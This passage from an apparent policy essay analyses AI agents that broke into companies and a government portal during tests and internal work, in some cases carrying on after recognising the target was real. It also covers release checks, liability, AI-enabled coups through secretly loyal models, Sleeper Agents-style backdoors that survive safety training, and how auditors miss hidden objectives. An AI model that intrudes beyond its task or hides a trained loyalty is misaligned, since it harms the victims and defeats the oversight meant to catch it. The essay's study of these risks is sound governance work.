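- One model took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on.
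- Another published a malicious program that ran on 15 computers. It then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security firm, to get further into that firm's systems.
- A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Irregular, an outside security firm, built the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding neither firm realised that the models did have access.

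Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Google says that the model stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real, and that the three companies know what happened. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* explains that Google had kept quiet because its safety measures had worked. This is an odd reason, since the model had already got into each company before it stopped. Meta has disclosed a similar case, and Anthropic a fourth, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

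| Event | Who suffered harm | Who found it | Days until the affected party or the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 10 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 6 until the public knew of the attack, 11 until it knew whose agents they were |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | Services Australia | OpenAI, in a later review | 84 until the agency heard, 98 until the public did |
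| Claude models enter three organisations, from April | Three organisations, and others that ran the malicious program | Anthropic, in a later review | For an April case, 88 to 117 until Anthropic sent notice, 91 to 120 until the public knew |
| Gemini enters three companies, May | Three companies | Irregular told developers in late July | 110 to 140 until the public knew |

The ranges are there because Anthropic and Google gave only the month.

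Most of these discoveries seem to go back to Hugging Face's security staff. Their announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a wider search of its own. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the other developers around then. OpenAI's own alarm had gone off on 19 July, so OpenAI might have found the attack anyway. But neither Services Australia nor the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. If Hugging Face had also missed the intruders, the public might have learned of these incidents much later.

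### A calculation with invented figures

The harm in these cases was modest, and we can't tell from them how much harm an agent could do at worst, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing a model would produce $6 billion in total benefits, $2 billion of which would go to the developer. The model also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster costing $1,000 billion. Its expected harm, the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion. The developer would bear only a tenth of this, because it would go bankrupt long before paying the rest.

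| $ billion | Developer | Everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 2 | 6 |
| Expected harm | 1 | 10 |
| Balance | +1 | −4 |

The developer gains by releasing the model, although society loses $4 billion on average. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an *externality*. The developer may not learn about this problem from experience, since 99 times out of 100 nothing goes wrong and the release looks like a good decision.

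A check could block this model, but it would also make mistakes. Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are as dangerous as this one, and that the rest are safe and worth $5 billion each to everyone together. The check catches 75 per cent of the dangerous models, wrongly stops 5 per cent of the safe ones, and costs $0.1 billion for each model it examines. On average, for each model:

- blocking dangerous models saves 0.20 × 0.75 × $4 billion = $0.6 billion;
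- false stops lose 0.80 × 0.05 × $5 billion = $0.2 billion;
- running the check costs $0.1 billion.

The check therefore gains $0.3 billion per model. Blocking a dangerous model saves $4 billion, because it avoids $10 billion of harm but gives up a $6 billion benefit. The check would break even if it wrongly stopped 12.5 per cent of the safe models. At 15 per cent, false stops would lose $0.6 billion per model, leaving a net loss of $0.1 billion per model.

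Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Gain per model, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None | +0.3 |
| Running the check costs twice as much | +0.2 |
| It catches 50 per cent of dangerous models | +0.1 |
| Only 10 per cent of models are dangerous | −0.03 |
| It wrongly stops 15 per cent of safe models | −0.1 |
| The chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent | −0.45 |
| The chance of disaster is 1.5 per cent | +1.05 |

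The chance of disaster makes the most difference here, and the cost of staff and offices, which people often complain about, makes little. Below 0.6 per cent, even a "dangerous" model does more good than harm on average. Above 2 per cent, the developer's own share of the harm exceeds its $2 billion, so it would hold the model back without being forced to. With these figures, the developer's interests conflict with everyone else's only when the chance of disaster is between 0.6 and 2 per cent.

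But this assumes that the developer knows the chance of disaster. In July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, although one of its teams had seen part of it. So an outside check could also help when a better-informed developer would have stopped, and in that case the power to see and report might be enough.

The false-stop rate is hard to measure because nobody sees what a blocked model would have done, whereas a dangerous model that gets through may cause a disaster that reveals the mistake. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster is likely to lose her job, while the people who would have benefited from a blocked model may never have heard of it. This gives her a reason to stop too many models, much as the developer has a reason to release too many. Officials could estimate the false-stop rate by letting a small number of users try some borderline models under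 close watch, though that would expose those users and possibly others to some risk.

The calculation also adds up interests, in dollars. It treats a dollar gained by a customer as offsetting a dollar lost by an outsider, which is one way of choosing the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that is often used to defend such sums: a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do compensate them. Measuring losses in dollars also makes those of poor people look small, since a poor family's house may be worth much less than a rich family's even though losing it is at least as bad. The case for the check would be much stronger if the board counted harm to outsiders at twice its dollar value, but the board would still have to explain why it chose that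 weight.

The example is about releases, but a check on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that was mainly responsible. The same arithmetic applies to a decision to train or test a model, with smaller benefits and perhaps smaller risks. But whoever checks those decisions has to know what is going on inside the company months before there is a product.

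### Tests can do harm too

Opponents of checks can also cite the incidents. Anthropic and Google hired an outside tester to find out whether their models were dangerous, and the tests led to break-ins. Developers often turn off some safeguards in such tests to see what a model can do without them. If the law required more tests, there might be more accidents.

The calculation so far has left out this real risk. The check's gain of $0.3 billion would disappear if examining a model had, on average, a three in 10,000 chance of causing the $1,000 billion disaster. That chance is so small that it would be hard to prove a test of a very capable model was safer.

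But the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins happened during OpenAI's internal work, so excluding outside testers would not have prevented them. Irregular was not an outside check either, since it worked for the developers. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran might have prevented its cases, or at least made them less likely. Neither precaution seems very expensive compared with the sums at stake. The objection therefore supports strict rules for tests, including tests by the check's own staff, more than it supports fewer tests.

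### How far voluntary disclosure goes

The public knows most of this because companies chose to disclose it. Anthropic chose to look through 141,006 test runs. OpenAI published a long account of its own failures and gave METR more than a thousand complete records. METR took no fee, but it accepted API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. If companies are this open without a law, a law may add little and could make them more guarded.

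However, each company decided for itself what to disclose. Anthropic published its cases within a week of finding them, while Google did not publish its own, which were similar in kind. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, after Hugging Face had already announced it, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed. Outsiders also can't tell how many break-ins they haven't heard about.

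A company that invites investigators can also limit what they look into. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans for preventing another attack were outside the scope. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report marks it. It also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered that companies might stop inviting investigators if the experience went badly for them. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this pressure makes them easier to believe, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about future invitations. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its cause, for instance a particular training run, and judge whether the developer's remedy would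 work.

Australia's government has begun a review that covers what AI companies should have to report, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. If companies had to notify victims within three days of finding a breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the notification passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the deadline would not have shortened that period. It could even make things worse, because a company that has to report whatever it finds has a reason not to search. A duty to report works better alongside a duty to search, and outsiders need to be able to check whether the company is searching.

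### Liability and insurance

Making developers pay for the harm they cause might remove the need for a check. In the example, the developer releases a harmful model because it bears only a tenth of the expected harm. If it had to bear more than a fifth, it would expect to lose more than the $2 billion it stands to gain, and would hold the model back. The developer, which knows the model best, would decide whether to release it, and nobody would have to set up a board or decide in advance which models are safe.

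Under full liability, the developer in this example would refuse to release any model with an expected harm above $2 billion, although society gains as long as the harm is below $6 billion. If the developer paid for a third of the harm, it would release a model whenever society gains, because it also gets a third of the benefit. This is an argument for matching the developer's share of the harm to its share of the benefit, either by adjusting its liability or by letting it earn more of the benefit.

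In a 1984 paper, the American economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and cost usually favour liability, because a developer generally understands its models better than an official does, and courts are needed only when somebody has suffered harm.

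The other two considerations count against liability here. To sue, a victim has to know that something happened and who did it. Hugging Face could have sued over the July attack once it knew whose agents had carried it out. At least two of Anthropic's victims knew nothing until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued without its disclosure. If companies regularly had to pay large damages after disclosing such incidents, they would probably disclose fewer of them.

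The ability to pay is the bigger problem. If the developer can raise only $100 billion, no court can make it pay for more than a tenth of a $1,000 billion disaster. Michigan had the same problem with the owner of the Edenville Dam. A richer developer could pay more, but much of an AI company's value comes from investors' hopes for future profits, and such a disaster would all but end those hopes. Liability therefore works well for harms of the size seen in 2026 but badly for a disaster as large as the one in the example.

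A government could require developers to carry insurance. With its own money at risk, the insurer would have good reason to inspect the developer's safeguards, which is something like the identity of interests that James Mill wanted. But the insurer would have no financial stake in losses above the policy's limit. Insurers are unlikely to offer cover of $1,000 billion, and they would have little past experience from which to set a price. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but the act also caps what the industry must pay for an accident, and a separate public agency inspects the plants.

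In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, courts should add punitive damages for the risk. In the example, $9 billion of the expected harm falls on others. Suppose a model of this kind has a 50 per cent chance of causing a minor incident that leads to a lawsuit. If damages for that incident were $18 billion, the developer would expect to pay the missing $9 billion, and it could afford the damages. The Hugging Face attack looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind. His proposal would help where a disaster would bankrupt the developer, but a judge would have to estimate how close the incident had come to a disaster, and people disagree about that more than about anything else in the calculation.

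Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Enforcement would be quick where it works, but these offences generally require somebody to have intended the intrusion, and it's hard to say who did when an agent broke in during a task about spending on medicines.

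### When people disagree about the chance of disaster

In the example, the check breaks even when a dangerous model has a 0.8 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Somebody who thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent will calculate that the check loses $1.05 billion per model. Both estimates are low, and there is no record of past disasters that could settle which is closer to the truth.

The incidents of 2026 help only a little in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, thought it "might be the last one we get". The attack is good evidence that agents can break into well-run companies without anyone telling them to, and that hundreds of them can cooperate to do so. It is much weaker evidence about whether such an attack could grow into a disaster.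 Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that figure describes tests with a particular fault, and using it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would be guesswork.

Many of the risk estimates come from people with a stake in the result. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find the risk small, while an evaluator whose work depends on public concern has a reason to find it large. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* explains that an evaluator that depends on the developer for access and contracts has a reason to be lenient.

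The disagreement can matter less if the check delays models instead of blocking them. Suppose each delay costs $1 billion and the developer uses the time to repair any model that really is dangerous. The check then breaks even at a chance of disaster of about 0.2 per cent. If the true chance is 1 per cent, it gains about $1.2 billion per model, and if it is 0.1 per cent, it loses about $0.14 billion, a small fraction of what blocking would lose. People who disagree by a factor of ten about the danger could still accept such a check, because its possible loss is small compared with its possible gain. This result depends on the developer being able to repair the model, which nobody has shown is always possible. If the fault remains after the delay, people must still choose between releasing the model and blocking it, with the same dispute about the odds.

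## A company that controls the leading AI system: the argument from unchecked power

The AI break-ins of 2026 were accidents, but a company's leaders could also deliberately use an AI system to gain power over other people, and the system might do exactly what they asked. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists the actors he fears might do this, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that the last entry is awkward for him, since he runs an AI company.

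His reasons are that AI companies control large data centres, know the most about using the most capable models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He thinks they could use their products to "brainwash" those people. A chief executive has little to gain from inventing a danger in his own industry, so his admission is some evidence that the danger is real. But he gives no example of a company that has tried this, and he ranks companies below every kind of government on his list.

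### Why rulers have needed other people

As Macaulay pointed out, rulers depend on other people to obey their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but the army replaced him and cleared the streets, killing at least several hundred people.

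Suppose each person who receives an order has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the leader needs fifty people to carry it out, the chance that they all obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If AI does most of the work and he needs only three people, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, because leaders pick people they trust and can replace those who refuse, as they did with General Xu. This raises the chance for fifty people above 0.5 per cent, but three loyal people are still much easier to find than fifty.

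Amodei makes the same point about dictatorships, which can be only as cruel as the people carrying out their orders allow. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this restraint, in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups:

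- A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them, and the army or the government then installs those systems.
- A few people keep to themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

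A company's leaders are well placed to build a secret loyalty into an AI model or to keep the model to themselves, because they decide how to train it and who can use it.

### How one company could pull ahead

Ajeya Cotra explains how a small lead could become decisive in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One company is a few months ahead when AI becomes good enough to do most AI research.
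2. Research then speeds up so much that a few months' lead becomes a very large gap in capability.
3. Everyone else needs AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. They need it to repair software before attackers find the holes, to detect fraud and to filter propaganda.
4. Only the leading company's AI is good enough for this, so the police and the army come to depend on it, even to protect themselves from that company.
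5. If the AI is loyal to the company or its chief executive, the government is in effect run by double agents. Or the company could sell the AI to nobody and use it to develop weapons that threaten the army.

Some numbers make the second step easier to judge. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If the leader's AI made research ten times faster, and the runner-up's AI reached the same stage three months later, the leader would gain 35 points in those three months, as much as in two and a half years at today's rate.

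The tenfold figure is invented and may be much too high. Experiments need time and computing power, and a company doesn't get more of either just because its AI thinks faster. If research only doubled in speed, the leader would gain 7 points in three months, a little less than the gap in 2026 between the best private models and the best ones anyone can download. The runner-up could also catch up by hiring the leader's staff or using the leader's products for its own research.

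The fourth step has already begun inside the companies. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use powerful AI to work out how to make AI safe. A model that secretly serves one person could pass that loyalty on if it also helps to train and test the next model.

This scenario combines three claims, though people often treat it as one. Power over AI has to be concentrated, somebody has to abuse it, and other people have to be unable to undo the abuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole chain.

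### Whether power over AI is concentrated

There is good evidence that a few firms control most of what is needed to build advanced AI. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes how a firm with a lot of computing power can build better models, attract more customers with them, and use the revenue to pay for the next generation. The models customers choose between may all run on the same firm's cloud or the same supplier's chips. According to Epoch AI, US companies have built every model that has led its index since 2023.

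But so far no company has kept the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for as long. Between February 2024 and the middle of 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If one company turned its AI against its customers, they could switch to another company's AI that was nearly as good, and use it to defend themselves. Amodei argues that this defence requires AI of comparable power, so it matters a great deal that rivals stay close.

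The count of 17 overstates how often one company overtakes another, because some models lost the lead to a newer model from the same company. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1-mini as a record-holder from September 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1 in December and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. So OpenAI led for about six and a half months, although neither model led for much more than three.

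The index also leaves out models that companies use only internally. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A company could fall behind on the public index while using a much better model in private, and its rivals might not know.

Models that anyone can download also limit the leader's power. A company can't withdraw a copy already running on somebody else's computer. Epoch AI finds that the best of these models have been about four months behind the best private ones since January 2026. That gap is reassuring at today's speed of research, but much less so if research speeds up enough to make several years' worth of progress in four months.

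Cotra says that keeping several companies level would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. A company that is seven weeks ahead can't spend three months repairing a model without risking its lead. So close competition, which makes deliberate abuse harder, may also make accidents like those of 2026 more likely.

Rivals may also have a common interest in avoiding outside checks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Amodei saying that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", which makes it very hard to restrain. James Mill predicted that separate interest groups would find a common interest at the expense of everyone outside them, and a standards body run by the largest AI companies could work this way. But Amodei has asked for a law that would bind his own company. Rivals can probably limit what one company does to the others better than they can protect people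 outside the industry.

Marciniak does not think that concentration in itself violates anyone's rights, since large firms can provide reliable services and make good tools widely available. He sees the greatest danger when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, nobody can see how the provider makes decisions, and there is no effective way to have them reviewed. This worry is close to the objection to domination, which applies even if the provider behaves well. The case for preventing a seizure of power, by contrast, needs evidence that somebody might attempt one.

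### Whether anyone would abuse it

No AI company is known to have tried to seize power. The evidence that one might try comes mostly from how people, including East India Company officials, have behaved with other kinds of power. This evidence supports the weaker form of Mill's argument, but not his claim that rulers are never satisfied.

There is some evidence that a person inside a company can change a widely used AI for political purposes. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. Users noticed within hours because the answers made no sense. A change that made Grok slightly more favourable to one politician might have lasted much longer.

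Several things could keep an incident like that from leading to a seizure of power, and one is that employees can refuse to take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But Google could still reverse course, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees will also have less influence as AI takes over more of their work, because an engineer's refusal to write a program has less effect if the chief executive can ask the AI for it. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code.

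The state is a larger obstacle, because governments have soldiers, police and courts, while an AI company depends on data centers that need a lot of electricity. The East India Company had an army of sixty thousand men and still lost its powers to Parliament. Amodei says that AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what they would need to do to build a dictatorship would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is a strong reply as long as the government can act without the company's help, but it weakens at the fourth step of Cotra's argument, when the officers who would arrest the chief executive rely on his AI to plan the arrest.

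A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. A commenter on a forum summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that someone who took power this way would have few people left to control the AI if it began to act for itself. That risk might deter a careful person, but people who try to seize countries are not always careful, and a failed attempt could leave everyone else with a powerful AI that nobody controls.

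### Whether people could undo it

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish disasters that people can eventually recover from, such as a pandemic, from those they can't, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove. They argue that we have to prevent permanent disasters because nobody gets a chance to learn from one.

AI might help create a dictatorship, and might also make it permanent, by replacing the people a dictator depends on. Dictatorships usually fall when soldiers stop obeying, allies change sides or the dictator dies without a reliable successor. AI soldiers might never desert, AI surveillance could find opponents before they organise, and an AI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. No government has ever worked like this, so there is very little evidence about whether it would last. Past dictatorships have all ended or changed, but they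 all depended on people, so their history is a weak guide to one that relied on AI.

People can also rely on AI without losing control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people who hand over a lot of work may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system or change the arrangement. A police force that can go back to its old methods within a week depends on its supplier much less than one that has dismissed its detectives. Governments could test how dependent they are by switching the AI off for a day and seeing what still works.

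If abuse can be reversed, there is a case for waiting until it happens and then correcting it, as Parliament tried to do with the East India Company, though that took decades and Indians suffered a great deal in the meantime. If abuse can't be reversed, a check has to be in place before anyone has enough power to ignore it. People who disagree about how likely irreversible abuse is could still agree to keep the means of recovery, such as trained staff and a second supplier, because these are also useful in an ordinary breakdown.

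### Checks against deliberate abuse

A developer's leaders normally want to prevent accidents, so outside reviewers looking for accident risks can learn a lot from the company's records and staff. Reviewers can't rely on either if the leaders themselves are planning to abuse their power.

| Check | Against accidents | Against abuse by leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internal use | Keep an untested model off the internet | Record who uses a model and for what, and limit how long the company has it to itself |
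| Approval by more than one person | A second engineer looks for mistakes | Somebody the chief executive can't dismiss has to agree |
| Audit | Test what the model does by mistake | Search for behaviour that somebody trained it to hide |

A check on releases does little to prevent abuse, because a company's leaders can use a model without releasing it. The check could even make things worse by extending the time that only the company has the model. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before release, and a board delays a release by another three months. If the board lets internal use continue, the company has the model to itself for six months instead of three. A delay should therefore cover internal use too, except for the work needed to test and repair the model.

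Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Governments and rivals could then defend themselves with the same model. But criminals could buy it too, and the water companies in the release board example would have good reason to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing advanced systems among several parties, which could mean a few public bodies and auditors instead of everyone. That seems safer for a model that is very good at hacking, though somebody has to choose the parties.

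People will also disagree about how much of a lead to allow. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Someone who mainly fears the Chinese government may want the leading American company to stay well ahead, while someone who mainly fears that company will want it to share its model. Both want to prevent a seizure of power, but a board that acts only on what they agree about couldn't decide whether to require sharing.

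Requiring a second person's approval brings back a small part of the restraint that soldiers and officials provided. In American nuclear missile crews, one officer can't launch a missile alone. But the rule doesn't bind the president, who can order a launch without anybody else's consent. An AI company could make the same mistake by requiring two engineers to approve a change while letting the chief executive order it and dismiss anyone who objects. The rule should also cover large uses of computing power, since a person with enough of it could run thousands of copies of a model for his own purposes. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways, and not to build or stockpile military hardware. He also says that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for AI companies, which is a good reason to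 have someone outside the company enforce such promises.

Hidden loyalties are the hardest of these problems to detect. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. An auditor who tested such a model only with 2023 in the prompt would have missed the hidden behaviour.

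In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This suggests that an auditor needs much more access than a customer has. Finding a real hidden loyalty would probably be harder, because a dishonest company could give the auditor altered training data, or a clean copy of the model instead of the one it uses. The auditor would have to confirm that the model being audited was the one in use, and repeat the audit whenever the company retrained it.

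Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. If this worked, AI that replaced soldiers and officials would refuse some of the orders those people might have refused. It would not refuse an order that a government had just made legal, so the rule would protect people from the company much better than from the state. An outsider would still have to verify the training, since an AI with a secret loyalty would also appear to obey the law until whoever it served needed it to break the law.

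## Asking the public to help write an AI model's rules

A company that trains an AI model has to decide how the model should behave, for example whether it may joke about religion or take sides on abortion. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public to help with such decisions. Each asked only about a thousand people, but they still disagreed, so the companies, like the release board, had to turn many opinions into one set of rules.

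Companies also combine people's preferences even when they don't set out to consult anybody. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually improve its answers with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Paid raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Raters can disagree about an answer, but the reward model gives it only one score.

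### How ratings become a single score

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *d* is the score of answer J minus the score of answer K, the predicted chance that a rater prefers J is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a larger gap brings the chance closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

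Halpern and colleagues explain why this works like a Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning a comparison equals the share of comparisons it won. An answer with a higher share of wins therefore gets a higher score, and a Borda count also ranks options by their share of wins. The match is exact only if the developer knows how raters would compare every pair and the reward model can score each answer separately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that designers often build in this voting rule while intending to stay neutral.

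Suppose a user asks for a joke to open a wedding speech. Answer J makes fun of a religion and answer K makes fun of the weather. Of 100 raters, 70 find J slightly funnier, while the other 30 belong to the religion and find J insulting. Say each of the 70 gains 1 unit of satisfaction if the model gives J instead of K, and each of the 30 loses 10. J is then worse overall by 230 units.

But the raters report only which answer they prefer. J wins 70 comparisons out of 100, so its score is higher than K's by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap would be the same if the 30 raters who chose K had hardly minded the joke. Training can then increase the majority's advantage. Suppose the model gave J and K equally often before training. At one setting, training makes it match the raters' split and give J 70 per cent of the time. If training pushes three times as hard towards high scores,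 the model gives J 93 per cent of the time, and at five times as hard, 99 per cent. Many developers also treat disagreement as noise and replace the raters' separate choices with the majority's choice before training, so the reward model receives no record of the 30 objections.

A Borda count can help a minority, but whether it does may depend on which answers happen to be on the list. Suppose the raters also see R, a polite refusal to joke. The 70 rank the answers J, K, R, and the 30 rank them K, R, J. A Borda count gives J 240 points, K 230 and R 130. Now the developer adds a reworded copy of R, which everybody ranks just below the original. A first place is now worth four points instead of three, and K wins with 330 points to J's 310, even though nobody has changed their mind about the jokes and nobody's favourite is a refusal.

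Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. The chair of the release board could steer a vote by choosing its order, and a developer can unintentionally do something similar through the answers it shows raters.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to give near-copies of an answer less weight. Halpern and colleagues describe one such method by Ariel Procaccia and other researchers, who proved that adding a near-copy under this method changes the other scores only slightly. Someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

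A reward model can also score two answers the wrong way round even when every rater prefers the same one. It has to score all answers, including ones no rater has seen, with a single set of parameters, so a better fit on some comparisons can mean a worse fit on others. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend this result to training on written principles, with each principle treated as a voter. They prove that an answer which is both less helpful and more toxic than another can get the higher score, and that several more flexible kinds of reward model don't rule this out. The proofs rely on specially constructed examples, so they don't show how often this happens. In a simplified setting, the problem disappears if the comparisons are spread evenly enough, which suggests that developers could reduce it by choosing their data carefully.

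A method called *Nash learning* doesn't use scores. It trains the model so that no rival model's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. In the release board's cycle, the trained model would choose R, A and H a third of the time each. According to Halpern and colleagues, the method also has about the smallest worst-case loss of total welfare of any that uses only anonymous comparisons. But because J beats K by 70 to 30, a model trained this way would give J every time, and the 30 raters who prefer K would never get it.

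To help them, the developer has to know how strongly people feel as well as which side won. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to distinguish people who hardly care from people with strong opposing views. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

The developer could then train several reward models, one for each group of raters. If it mixed them in proportion to the groups' sizes, the model would give J 70 per cent of the time and K 30 per cent, a kind of proportional representation. Or the model could give each user the sort of joke they like, which seems even better when nobody else hears it. But personal settings work badly when an answer affects other people. If a user wants help breaking into a water company's computers, the model needs to follow a rule that applies to everyone rather than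 that user's preferences.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose making such a rule openly. A developer would estimate each person's or group's preferences separately, state how much weight each gets, and choose the behaviour with the highest weighted total. The developer could also limit how much any person or group may lose. In the wedding example, K has the higher total by 230 units when the weights are equal. With a strict enough limit on losses, the developer would choose K even if the 70 cared much more about their joke.

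People would then have a reason to exaggerate. If each of the 70 claimed to gain 10 units from J, their total of 700 would outweigh the 300 on the other side. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules that remove this incentive. One counts only each person's vote on each question, but then the 70–30 majority would win again. Another picks a person at random and follows that person's wishes, so K would appear 30 per cent of the time. The minority would get a fair share of the jokes, but the rule wouldn't protect them from the joke that insults them.

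### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic tried asking the public what rules an AI model should follow. It already used *Constitutional AI*, in which an AI model compares pairs of answers according to a written list of principles, the "constitution", and the developer trains on the results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a list is easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of hired raters. But Anthropic had written the list itself, borrowing from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

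Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, consulted 1,002 American adults to help write an AI model's rules (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey firm's tools didn't allow matching by race. It also left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

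The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The team then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. It counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution could not give the model any means of reporting. That is a sensible reason, but excluding such statements meant that participants could not ask Anthropic to change anything except the list of principles.

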